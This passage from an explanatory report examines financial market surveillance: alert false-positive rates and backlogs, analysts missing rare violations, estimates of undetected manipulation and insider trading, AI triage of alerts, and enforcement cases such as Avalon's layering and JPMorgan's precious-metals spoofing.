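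Even a system with mostly false alerts can produce most of a regulator's cases. Over 70% of the FCA's market abuse investigations originate from STORs, according to *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions* by ACA Global, a consultancy that sells compliance services. Tips are important too, with informants playing a key part in 15 of the SEC's 45 insider-trading enforcement actions in 1985 and 1986.

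Computer security teams face even worse ratios. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% were real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A more accurate rule of the same kind wouldn't have prevented those alerts, because what the rule described had really happened. The same is true of the market maker's alert, since she did cancel her sell orders right after buying.

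### Backlogs

If a team can review 100 alerts a day and receives 110, its backlog grows by 10 a day, or about 2,500 a year. A team with enough capacity on average can still fall behind on busy days. In the simplest queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(c − a) days, where c is the team's daily capacity and a is the average number of alerts that arrive each day. A team that can review 100 alerts a day takes a tenth of a day on average if 90 arrive, and a whole day if 99 do. *The impact of false and nuisance alarms on the design optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues) models guards who respond to alarms at a secure site, and finds that even low rates of false alarms can create queues and slow the response.

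False alerts may also make each review slower. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers at an American university played junior security analysts. They judged 50 alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% for the other. Nobody told the volunteers these rates or whether their answers were right. The median volunteer took 13.4 minutes in the first group and 18.8 in the second, or 40% longer. The researchers didn't compare the time spent on true and false alarms, though, so the second group may have been slower only because false alarms take longer to check.

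In the experiment, the median precision of the volunteers' escalations also fell from 80% to 33%. The lower base rate of true alarms explains most of this fall. If people in the group with 86% false alarms had judged each alarm as well as the other group did, they would have escalated about 6 of their 7 true alarms and 9 of their 43 false ones, for a precision of 40%. The two groups made the right decision about equally often, 75% and 76% of the time.

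In July 2023, Velocity Clearing, a brokerage in New Jersey, replaced a surveillance system that had raised fewer than 200 alerts a day. The new one raised about 15.2 million alerts for possible layering, spoofing, wash trading and other manipulation, according to FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance*. In early 2025, over 5.2 million were still waiting for review. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* reports that the firm settled with FINRA on 30 September 2025. All of the alerts came before then, so the new system must have averaged more than 25,000 per trading day. Even at two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 100 people working full time.

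Even a much smaller backlog can involve many trades. FindKnowDo's *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading* describes firms that failed to review about 1,000 options alerts covering some 125,000 trades. They paid $3 million for this and other surveillance failures. Backlogs also affect other kinds of supervision. FINRA (2026) fined Barclays Capital $325,000 in a case where pandemic office closures had contributed to a large backlog in checking employees' outside brokerage accounts.

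Delays weaken evidence, because witnesses forget things and, SEC staff believed, judges were less sympathetic when the evidence was old. In GAO's review, 88 of the 468 referrals took more than a year to reach the SEC, mainly because staff had to process brokers' records by hand. In one case, NASD noticed unusual trading in Chomerics just before a takeover announcement in March 1985. It sent the SEC its findings on 40 customer accounts and nine brokers almost 20 months later.

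### Hasty closure

A firm can also eliminate its backlog by closing alerts without investigating them. An analyst who has found nothing in her last 200 alerts has good reason to expect nothing in the next one. In the example with 10 million sequences, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.1% of the time and miss all 90 violations, so a manager can't detect this by checking the accuracy of analysts' decisions.

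In several earlier laboratory studies cited in the paper on the intrusion experiment, researchers told people how reliable an alarm system was. When told it was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, people acted on roughly that share of the alarms. If analysts did the same with alerts that are right 0.9% of the time, and chose at random, they would investigate about 90 of the 10,090 alerts and catch fewer than one violation a day on average. People who had too little information to check an alarm tended to accept all the alarms or ignore them all. This is a good argument for attaching the news and trading history to each alert, as SONAR did. It is less clear how far the results apply to compliance analysts, who must work out for themselves how reliable their alerts are and whose employer can be punished for ignoring one.

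Velocity's old system raised nearly 150,000 alerts between December 2019 and June 2023, according to Nicholson in *FINRA Fines Velocity Clearing $1 Million for Lapses in Manipulative-Trading Surveillance*. The firm closed more than 147,000 of them without investigating the trading or the customers' patterns over time. It closed about a third on the day they opened. Closing an alert quickly is sensible when the explanation is obvious, but the firm hadn't looked for one. Velocity had too few compliance staff and gave them no written guidance or training on how to review an alert, so fatigue was probably not the main cause.

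TradeStation Securities also had too few reviewers. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities* reports that the firm's system raised about 100 alerts per trading day from 2016 to 2019, for two or three analysts who also had other duties. At SONAR's 15 to 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them would have taken 25 to 33 hours a day, or three to four people working full time.

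### Missing rare violations

Even people who look carefully miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists mostly study this with visual search tasks, such as finding a T among many Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one simulated baggage task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

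*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared rare targets, present in 1% to 30% of the images, with targets present in about half. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from everything else hardly changed, but people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which is a sign of publication bias.

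The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Analysts seldom find out whether a case they closed was a violation, so these experiments may overstate the effect on them. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shift the opposite way and start counting milder cases as targets. A surveillance team that did the same would send the regulator more weak reports.

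Attention is part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

*Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018) describes a more extreme experiment from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Each of 58 people viewed 1,000 images, with up to seven seconds per image. The last image always contained a target. In the group where this was the only target, 1 of 14 people found it. The rarity of targets may not explain this result, because nobody in the group that had 100 targets found the last one either, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Even when half the images contained targets, people detected only about half of the targets. A follow-up,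 *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021), used simulated alarms at a fence, but it had only 12 participants and its videos turned out to be too easy.

In the intrusion experiment, people caught an average of 78% of the true alarms in the group where half of all alarms were false, and 69% in the group where 86% were false. The difference was not significant, but people in the second group had only seven true alarms to find, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The paper cites a study in which people became worse at catching phishing emails only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Trade alerts can be false about that often, as the SWAT figures show. But an analyst who spends 15 minutes on an alert and can look up the client's history has a very different job from someone who glances at a picture for a few seconds. The rarity of true alerts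 probably makes analysts miss a larger share of them, but these experiments can't show how much larger.

Enforcement cases can't settle the question either, because a regulator seldom knows why an analyst missed something. The case of SpeedRoute, a brokerage that FINRA fined, is consistent with the effect. From August 2017 to at least August 2021, its reviewers didn't look for patterns such as two traders at the same client who consistently traded against each other, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines SpeedRoute for alleged rule violations*. When they asked clients about an alert, they often accepted vague or repetitive answers. Reviewers might behave like this because they expect to find nothing or because they were poorly trained.

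Attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered known targets through the search and gave feedback after each. People missed fewer targets, but the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often they had practised on it. A firm that planted fake wash trades among its alerts might therefore get better at spotting wash trades without getting better at spotting layering. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read every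 image, which doubles the number of readings.

### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest remedy is to raise the thresholds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stricter setting lowers the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.02% and recall from 90% to 60%. The system now produces about 2,060 alerts a day instead of 10,090, and precision increases from 0.9% to 2.9%, but the system misses 40 violations a day instead of 10.

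This can still be an improvement, even though recall on paper falls by a third. If the team can only review 2,000 alerts properly and picks them at random, it will see about 18 violations a day with the old setting and 58 with the new one. This is why it made sense for NASD to tune SONAR to its analysts' capacity.

Regulators may not accept this argument if the thresholds become too strict. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* describes a firm whose spoofing and layering alerts ignored any order the trader had entered more than a minute before the trade, as well as any order priced better than the best price then available in the market. FINRA found these settings too narrow. A manipulator who knew about the one-minute limit could have avoided an alert by waiting slightly longer before trading.

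Narrow settings also tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a public collection of computer security rules. When a rule raises too many false alerts, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which might stop the rule from applying to a particular program. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Each exclusion may have been a sensible way to solve an immediate problem, but removing it later requires somebody to remember why it was there.

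Better information can reduce false alerts without lowering recall. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that SONAR saved about 6,000 hours of review in four months, equivalent to the work of nine of about 30 positions. NASD used the time to work more thoroughly on the remaining cases.

A firm can find out how many violations its thresholds miss by sampling cases below them, but this takes a lot of reviewer time. In the original example, ten violations a day are hidden among almost 10 million sequences without an alert. Someone who read 1,000 random sequences a day would need about 1,000 days to find one. Sampling near misses, as NASD did, works better. If half of the missed violations were among 10,000 near misses, a team that read 200 of them a day would find one about every ten days, after 500 to 670 hours of work. Finding no violations is also weak evidence that there are few. If a random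 sample of 300 near misses contains none, the true share could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size), or 100 violations among the 10,000.

With risk ranking, analysts start with the alerts that seem most likely to be serious. The SEC ranked its referrals in a similar way in the 1980s. A case with little money at stake was still worth pursuing if the facts were clear, but not if it would be hard to prove. Ranking doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and if analysts never reach the bottom of the list, violations there go unnoticed just as they would with a higher threshold. The firm is in a worse legal position, though, because its records show an alert that nobody read. A manipulator who keeps each profit small may also stay near the bottom of the list for years.

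Grouping alerts by trader would have helped SpeedRoute, whose reviewers didn't track which traders kept causing alerts. It can also save a lot of work. If a market maker triggers 300 alerts a day, an analyst can check once whether the market maker really offers to buy and sell at similar sizes, instead of closing each alert separately. But one wrong decision then affects all 300 alerts. Alert counts alone are also misleading, because the busiest honest traders will have the most alerts. Grouping also depends on knowing which accounts are linked, as the wash-trading rule does.

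### AI triage

A bank can also have an AI model read every alert first, check the news and the client's history, and either close the alert or pass it to an analyst with a summary. Anthropic's transcript search worked in a similar way. Suppose the model closes 95% of the 10,000 false alerts but also 10% of the 90 true ones. The analysts then receive 81 true alerts and 500 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to 14%. Reviewing them takes about 18 to 24 people instead of 315 to 420, but the bank misses nine more violations a day.

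It isn't clear whether models do this well on trade alerts, and results from computer security suggest caution. *HIDBench* (2026) tests how well language models find attacks in records of computer activity. Their average precision was 78% on one set of records and 7% on a later, harder set from the same source. On another pair of sets, it fell from 84% to 24%. The harder sets contained several attacks mixed together, which the models had trouble separating. A bank that tested a model on last year's alerts could see a similar drop in precision when its clients or the market changed.

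Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the older models in the test, wrongly flagged up to 1.4% of harmless events. At that rate, a model that searched all 10 million order sequences would raise about 140,000 false alerts a day. If it reviewed only the 10,000 that a simpler system had already flagged, it would raise 140. It therefore makes sense to use the model as a second filter, but the estimate of 140 is too low because those 10,000 sequences all looked suspicious enough to trigger an alert, so they will be harder to judge than ordinary trading. Whatever made the market maker look like a manipulator to the first system may also mislead the model.

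The model's work, like an analyst's, is hard to check because mistakes are rare. In the example it closes about 9,500 alerts a day, nine of them wrongly, so someone who reread 1,000 of the closed alerts would expect to find about one mistake. If the model got worse and wrongly closed 20 violations a day, the same check would find about two, an increase that could easily be chance. The case records the bank has to keep may not help much either, because a language model can write a plausible reason for every alert it closes. The lack of investigation at Velocity was easy to see, but a regulator would have to check a model's explanations against the trades.

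## How much misconduct does surveillance miss?

A surveillance team can estimate its precision from its own files, because analysts record a decision on every alert they review. It can't estimate recall the same way, because recall also depends on violations that nobody noticed, which leave no file. A bank that reported 40 clients for insider dealing last year would have the same records whether it caught 40 insiders out of 50 or 40 out of 5,000.

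Past prosecutions are of limited use for testing how much a surveillance system misses. There are few of them, and *Needles in a haystack* (Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte, 2025) names the shortage of labelled cases as one reason insider trading is still so hard to detect. They are also a biased sample. SONAR, for example, probably exposed mostly insiders whose stocks had moved unusually, so a new system could catch nearly all of these known cases and still miss every insider whose stock had not.

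### Separating the offence from the prosecution

Economists can estimate undetected misconduct with detection-controlled estimation, a method Jonathan Feinstein developed in 1990. Let M be the probability that somebody manipulated a particular price, and D the probability that a regulator then catches and prosecutes the manipulator. The share of prices that lead to a prosecution is M × D. If that share is 0.004%, M could be 1% and D 0.4%, or M could be 0.01% and D 40%. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a factor that affects how likely people are to manipulate prices but not how likely they are to be caught, or the reverse.

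*Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2012) shows how to estimate undetected manipulation using an example of 100 imaginary people, half of them clever. Ten people in each half enjoy risk, and these 20 are the manipulators. The regulator catches nine of the ten in the less clever half but only one in the clever half. Counting prosecutions would therefore suggest that there are ten manipulators, nine of them from the less clever half. A better estimate uses the rate from the less clever half, where the regulator catches more manipulators and found that nine of the ten risk-lovers manipulate. Applying that rate to the ten clever risk-lovers gives nine manipulators there too, for a total of 18, which is close to the true 20.

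The calculation assumes that cleverness doesn't affect who offends. If clever people were more honest, and only one of the ten clever risk-lovers had ever manipulated a price, the regulator's records would be the same and the researcher would still estimate nine. The credibility of such an estimate therefore depends largely on whether the researcher chose the right factors.

### Manipulated closing prices

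Investment funds usually report their value using closing prices, so a fund manager who buys heavily in the last minutes of a quarter can make the fund look better and earn more. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš searched US and Canadian regulatory and court records from 1997 to 2009 for prosecutions over manipulated closing prices. They found 184 usable instances in 31 stocks and compared them with about 1.25 million closing prices that led to no prosecution.

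The model predicted manipulation from facts that a manipulator would know in advance, such as whether it was the last day of a quarter and how many analysts followed the stock. It predicted detection from what happened around the close, such as whether the price jumped and then fell back the next morning. These events come after the decision to manipulate, so they can't have caused it. However, manipulators can guess beforehand how far their buying will move the price, and that guess could affect their decision. The results were similar when the model let the price jump affect both predictions.

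Traders manipulated an estimated 1.1% of closing prices, while regulators prosecuted manipulation in 0.004% of all closing prices. For every manipulated closing price that led to a prosecution, an estimated 308 to 326 did not.

The model treats detection and prosecution as a single step, so the 0.3% or 0.4% is not the recall of surveillance alone. The prosecution rate would be 0.4% if surveillance flagged half of all manipulated prices and regulators prosecuted 0.8% of those, or if surveillance flagged only 1% and regulators prosecuted 40% of those. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš think that many cases drop out at both steps. Proving intent often requires a recorded phone call or an email, and regulators without one sometimes just warn the trader.

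The 184 instances also come from only eight legal cases, the last of them about trading in 2005. When Comerton-Forde and Putniņš left out each case in turn and predicted it from the other seven, their model ranked a prosecuted price above an unprosecuted one about 90% of the time. This is a good result, but it shows only that the model can recognise the kind of manipulation that regulators prosecute, not how many cases they missed. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "hundreds for every prosecution".

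### Insider trading before company news

Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, applied the same method to US company announcements from 1996 to 2016. They predicted insider trading from factors such as how easy the stock was to trade and how strongly its price reacted to the news. They predicted detection from the regulators' budgets and unusual trading on the day before the announcement.

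| | Mergers and acquisitions | Quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 6,712 | 162,677 |
| Share with a prosecution | 5.4% | 0.05% |
| Estimated share with insider trading (95% interval) | 19.8% (16.2–22.8%) | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) |
| Estimated chance of prosecution | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Share with a prosecution, according to the model | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. This is approximate because both probabilities vary between announcements, but it should be close to the actual share of announcements with a prosecution. For mergers, it is half the actual share, though Patel and Putniņš put it at 3–4%, which is closer. For earnings, the model implies about 13 times as many prosecutions as there were. Patel and Putniņš consider this well calibrated because both figures are below 1%, but that is a very loose standard when the actual share is 0.05%.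 If insiders do trade before 5% of earnings announcements, prosecutors reach about one in 94 of those announcements rather than one in seven.

Another of their checks gave the opposite of the expected result. They split the mergers in half by how likely the model rated them to involve insider trading, and compared price changes in the five days before the news. Prices rose by 2.8% in the more suspicious half and by 4.6% in the other. They attribute this to the suspicious half containing smaller companies, where inside information is worth more. That may be true, but they had said beforehand that a mismatch with the expected effects of insider trading would point to a problem with the estimates.

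The merger figure has some outside support. Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam concluded from options trading that up to 25% of US mergers and acquisitions from 1996 to 2012 may have involved insider trading, according to PBS's *Study* (2014). Rumours and good guesses can also cause unusual options trading, so the two figures could agree by chance. One in five is still a reasonable working estimate for mergers, but the earnings estimate is much less trustworthy.

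### Price rises before UK takeovers

The FCA publishes a market cleanliness statistic rather than trying to count offences. The statistic is the share of takeover announcements that follow an abnormal rise in the target's share price. It was 41.1% for 2025, with a five-year average of 33.74%, according to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*.

*A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2024) describes the FCA's current method. The FCA takes the target's return over the 48 hours before the announcement and ranks it against the stock's returns over other 48-hour periods in the preceding months. It does the same for 500 randomly chosen UK stocks. The rise counts as abnormal if the target's rank is in the top 10% of the group. Comparing the target with other stocks prevents a general market rally from looking like a leak.

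With that threshold, about a tenth of takeovers would count as abnormal even if nobody leaked. If every leak moved the price enough to count, a statistic of 41.1% would mean leaks before about 35% of takeovers. But legal buying can also move the price, as when journalists or analysts correctly predict a takeover and investors act on the prediction. And an insider who bought a week earlier, or too little to move the price, doesn't affect the statistic, so it could be higher or lower than the true rate of insider dealing.

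The measure is also noisy. From 2020 to 2023 the new method had about 65 usable takeovers a year, which gives a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. With a sample of that size, the increase from 37.8% in 2024 to 41.1% in 2025 would come from about two takeovers. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* gives figures of 10% for 2018, 8% for 2021 and 25% for 2022 under the old method, which also used a top-10% threshold. Taken literally, the 2018 and 2021 figures would mean that there were no leaks.

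The new method gives higher values mainly because it includes trading on the day of the announcement. When the FCA introduced the method, it said that reports, alerts and market intelligence showed no increase in market abuse. This is only mildly reassuring, since reports and alerts leave out any abuse that went undetected.

The FCA has two companion measures. The first is the share of potentially price-sensitive announcements preceded by abnormally high trading volume, which was 8.1% (154 of 1,898) in 2025. The second is the share of trading in sensitive periods that came from accounts that don't normally trade a security but traded it heavily in the right direction just before the news and made a significant profit. That share was 5.5%, up from 4.1% in 2024. All three measures rose in 2025, while the number of STORs fell. Volatile markets and chance could explain this, but the same pattern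 would be expected if firms were missing more misconduct. *As suspicious M&A share trading rises* (Boguslawski, 2026) reports that the FCA has responded by looking harder at how people handle confidential information during a takeover, instead of relying only on prosecutions.

### How cases begin

Most of the FCA's market abuse investigations start from STORs, and some of those STORs begin with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert. The FCA also accepts market observations, which are for concerns that don't call for a STOR. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), it received 302 of them in 2025, and nearly 200, or about two-thirds, were about market manipulation. The share among STORs was 18%. Perhaps traders notice manipulation by strangers, which costs them money, more readily than firms notice it among their own clients.

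Regulators also learn of misconduct from whistleblowers. The FCA reviewed 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, and whistleblowers' information led to 523 instances of direct action, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). These figures cover every kind of financial misconduct, not just market abuse. In the US, the SEC has paid for tips since 2010. By 2016 it had received more than 14,000, of which about 1,000 concerned insider trading. These totals don't show how many cases began with a firm reporting itself.

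Investigations also uncover offences that no alert would have found. In some prosecuted cases, traders tried to push up a closing price, but it stayed flat or fell. Software that looks for price jumps would have missed these attempts, but investigators who already suspect a trader can go through all of the trader's records.

A firm could use cases like these to estimate its own recall. If it learns of 20 violations from tips, complaints and regulators, and its system had raised an alert on eight of them, its recall on those cases is 40%. The estimate is biased because people can only report offences they know about, so the sample leaves out a trader who works alone and tells nobody. But the estimate takes little work, and the cases don't depend on the firm's own alerts.

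### The missing odd eighths

Some cases begin when outsiders analyse public data. In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks on Nasdaq, where dealers competed to quote prices. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If the bid and the ask are both at even eighths, they are at least 25 cents apart. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth.

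NASD was responsible for policing these dealers and already had its SWAT system. But there was nothing wrong with any single quote. A dealer can offer shares at $20¼ for all sorts of good reasons, and no rule required anyone to use odd eighths. Comparing him with his own past or with other dealers in the same stock wouldn't have helped either, because avoiding them was normal. An alert also needs an event to trigger it, and here the evidence was quotes that nobody made. The pattern appears only when someone counts price fractions over a large number of quotes and compares one stock with another. (Trading algorithms that learned not to undercut each other would be hard to catch for the same reason.)

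Christie and Schultz considered innocent explanations, including the theory that traders stick to rounder prices to make bargaining quicker, but these didn't fit the data. That left the possibility that dealers were colluding, perhaps without an explicit agreement. Newspapers covered the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using many more odd eighths, and the gap between bid and ask fell by almost half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. Virtually all of the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together.

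Investors filed many class-action lawsuits that summer. The SEC also investigated, and in its 1996 report it criticised NASD for failing to police its own market.

Economists continued to disagree about the cause. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the wide gaps to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whether or not he quoted the best price. A dealer then gains little by offering a better price, so wide gaps can last without collusion. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved to other exchanges and found that the gaps narrowed, though he had worked as a consultant for the investors suing the dealers. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) suggest that dealers could have enforced collusion because Nasdaq displayed each dealer's name next to his quote, which let the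 others harass or refuse to trade with anyone who undercut them.

The sudden switch is hard to explain by preference trading, because brokers' habits didn't change overnight. Dealers might have changed an innocent custom out of fear of lawsuits, but if the wide gaps reflected real costs, it is odd that they could do so within a day. Either way, investors had been paying too much in a market with automated surveillance, and two academics noticed this rather than the surveillance system.

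### Does surveillance deter misconduct?

If surveillance deters misconduct, its main benefit won't show up in any count of cases. *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2013), the broadest study of this deterrence, covers 22 exchanges in 17 countries from January 2003 to June 2011. It counts a suspected case when a stock moves by more than three standard deviations around a news announcement and no other news explains the move. It measures surveillance by how many kinds of manipulation each exchange said, in a confidential survey, that it monitored.

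An increase of one standard deviation in surveillance was associated with 67% fewer suspected cases per trade, but 26% more profit per case. Multiplying the two suggests that total suspected profits were about 58% lower. More detailed trading rules were associated with 23% fewer cases and 53% more profit per case, so the same rough calculation suggests that total profits were 17% higher. Insiders may respond to a greater risk of being caught by waiting for more valuable information. But the average profit per case would also rise if the smallest cases disappeared and everyone else behaved as before.

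This is weak evidence that surveillance caused the difference. Exchanges choose how much to monitor, and those that monitor more probably differ in many other ways, only some of which the study controls for. The suspected cases are price movements, not proven offences, and they come from organisations with a commercial interest in surveillance.

Aitken and colleagues have better evidence on trading rules, because an EU directive changed the rules on many exchanges at once in November 2007. Suspected cases per trade then fell by 44% in the countries it covered, but they also fell by 32% elsewhere, so much of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The study tests the change in rules, so it can't settle the question about surveillance.

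Studies of enforcement have similar problems. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a 1% larger regulatory budget reduces closing-price manipulation by 2% and raises the prosecution rate by 1.5%. But budgets grew steadily over the period, so other changes in those years could be responsible. Patel and Putniņš find that the estimated share of earnings announcements with insider trading fell from over 10% to below 5% after the SEC started paying whistleblowers in 2010. This finding relies on their less trustworthy earnings model, and prosecutors had also begun an unprecedented campaign against insider trading with the arrest of the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, according to a paper quoted in Quantpedia's *How Common is Insider Trading?*.

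Laboratory markets make it easier to isolate the effect of a penalty, because the experimenter decides whether there is one. In *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2011) gave some participants a reason to manipulate the closing price. When these manipulators risked a penalty, they traded less aggressively and changed the timing of their trades. This is partial deterrence, since less aggressive manipulation should distort prices less, but it also makes the remaining manipulators harder to catch.

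## How do traders avoid detection, and how do surveillance teams respond?

Traders in real markets have more ways to avoid detection than the manipulators in the laboratory experiment did. They can split their activity so that nobody sees all of it, imitate honest trading, send messages where their employer can't read them, or learn what triggers an alert and stay below it. Enforcement cases document all of these methods, but only for traders who got caught, so the most successful methods are probably missing.

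### Activity split across accounts, exchanges and products

Avalon was a trading firm based in Kiev, with traders in Eastern Europe and Asia. It reached US markets through Lek Securities, a New York brokerage, where its traders used sub-accounts within one main account. According to the SEC's *Complaint* of March 2017, Avalon used layering hundreds of thousands of times between December 2010 and September 2016, in hundreds of stocks on numerous exchanges. It earned more than $21 million this way, although a single instance brought in very little. In July 2015, for example, one trader pushed the share price of the retailer Cabela's up and then down, and made about $230 in a minute.

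Avalon's other scheme combined shares with options. On 3 October 2014 it bought 32,549 shares of Deckers, a shoe company, in eight and a half minutes. Its purchases made up about 70% of all trading in the stock in that time, and the price rose by 0.8%. A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and it loses value when the share price rises, so put options on Deckers became cheaper. Avalon then bought put options covering 95,100 shares. The share price fell back, partly because Avalon sold its shares, and the options gained value. Avalon lost $29,707 on the shares but made $54,640 on the options, for a net profit of $24,933. It did this more than 600 times from 2012 to 2015 and earned over $7 million.

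Avalon looks like an investor who bought at a bad time if you see only its share records, and like one who bought at a good time if you see only its options records. Many firms still keep these records apart. *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* quotes Andrew Adams, who runs trade surveillance for Europe and Asia at the Royal Bank of Canada, describing most systems as "instrument-by-instrument, desk-by-desk, venue by venue".

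A cross-market alert combines the records and might look for a customer who dominates trading in a stock for a few minutes, loses money on the shares, and makes a larger profit on options on the same stock within the hour. Many honest traders buy shares and put options together because one offsets the risk of the other, so the combination alone isn't suspicious. Avalon stood out because it bought the shares first, moved their price as it bought, and accepted losses on them hundreds of times.

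The Bats exchange used cross-market analysis to find Avalon's layering in July 2013. Its staff looked at the time between many orders appearing on one side of the order book and all of them disappearing, and checked which broker had traded on the other side during that time. Lek's identification number kept coming up. Bats told Lek that it had seen 1,700 instances in two days.

A broker's number covers all of that broker's customers, so the orders and the trades could in principle have come from different people. The CAT's customer identifier, which regulators didn't have at the time, mostly removes this doubt. But it would not have connected all of Avalon's activity, because for a while Avalon's traders ran the options scheme through an investment firm's account at another broker, where they would have looked like a different customer. To link the two, an analyst would have had to notice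 that both customers traded in the same unusual way. The other broker recognised the scheme from its own records and objected, so the traders moved it back to Lek.

Detecting the manipulation did not stop it. After the warning from Bats, Lek sent Avalon's orders to other exchanges. FINRA told Lek in September 2012 that Avalon's trading looked like layering, and was still sending monthly warnings four years later. Avalon was Lek's most lucrative customer between 2012 and 2016. Avalon could easily detect layering, and charged its traders more for it than for other strategies. Nathan Fayyer, who helped run Avalon, told the leader of a group of traders that "we will see right away if you are layering".

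In 2019 Lek Securities and its chief executive, Sam Lek, admitted the facts and agreed to pay almost $2 million, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2019). The brokerage also had to hire an independent compliance monitor. That November the SEC announced that a jury had found Avalon, Fayyer and his partner Sergey Pustelnik liable on all counts. Each had to pay a $7.5 million penalty. An appeals court upheld the judgment (SEC, 2022), almost ten years after FINRA's first warning.

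### Spoofing that resembles market making

The market maker in the layering example cancelled her orders for a good reason, and a manipulator can claim the same reason. In 2010 Christopher Jordan, a former precious metals trader at JPMorgan, told the CFTC under oath that he cancelled orders only if he had changed his mind or made a mistake. Eight years later he admitted to an FBI agent that he had tried to mislead the market by placing orders he intended to cancel.

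The CFTC (2020) found that from at least 2008 to 2016, traders on JPMorgan's precious metals and US Treasury desks, including the heads of both, placed hundreds of thousands of futures orders that they meant to cancel. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date.) The bank agreed to pay $920 million, made up of a $436 million penalty, $312 million in restitution and $172 million in surrendered profits.

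A metals trader would typically place a genuine order that showed the market only part of its size, then place large, fully visible orders on the other side. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, who ran the metals desk, went on trial in 2022. They hardly disputed that their trading fitted this pattern, but argued that honest trading could produce it too. In *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), Judge Kirsch describes how prosecutors persuaded the jury otherwise.

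The first part of the evidence was statistical. In a set of 100 trading episodes, 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's suspected spoof orders traded, compared with 79.11% in his genuine orders. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22% and 90.11%. A low fill rate alone would prove little, since most orders on US stock exchanges also end in cancellation. The gap between the two kinds of order is much harder to explain, because a market maker who wants to trade on both sides should see them fill at fairly similar rates over time. Picking episodes because they looked like spoofing would have guaranteed a large gap, but Kirsch notes that the traders' wider activity showed the same pattern.

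Three former colleagues who admitted their own spoofing also testified that they had watched Smith spoof regularly, and two of them said the same of Nowak. One remembered Smith complaining when other traders accepted his spoof orders, and another saw him throw his glasses at the screen when it happened. After compliance officials told the desk to stop spoofing because regulators were looking into it, a colleague heard Smith say, "There goes the business." Nowak coached a trader before a compliance review, saying, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." Prosecutors matched chats in which the traders discussed orders they wanted to fill to records of large orders they had quickly cancelled on the other side of the market.

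Smith and Nowak also argued that they had planned to cancel only if their other order filled first, and that an order someone would be content to trade under some conditions isn't a spoof. The trial judge had told the jury that it must find an unconditional intention to cancel, and the jury found one. On appeal, Kirsch wrote that a spoofer naturally waits for the genuine order to fill before cancelling, and that the intention that matters is the one the trader has when placing the order. Prosecutors can prove that intention with circumstantial evidence.

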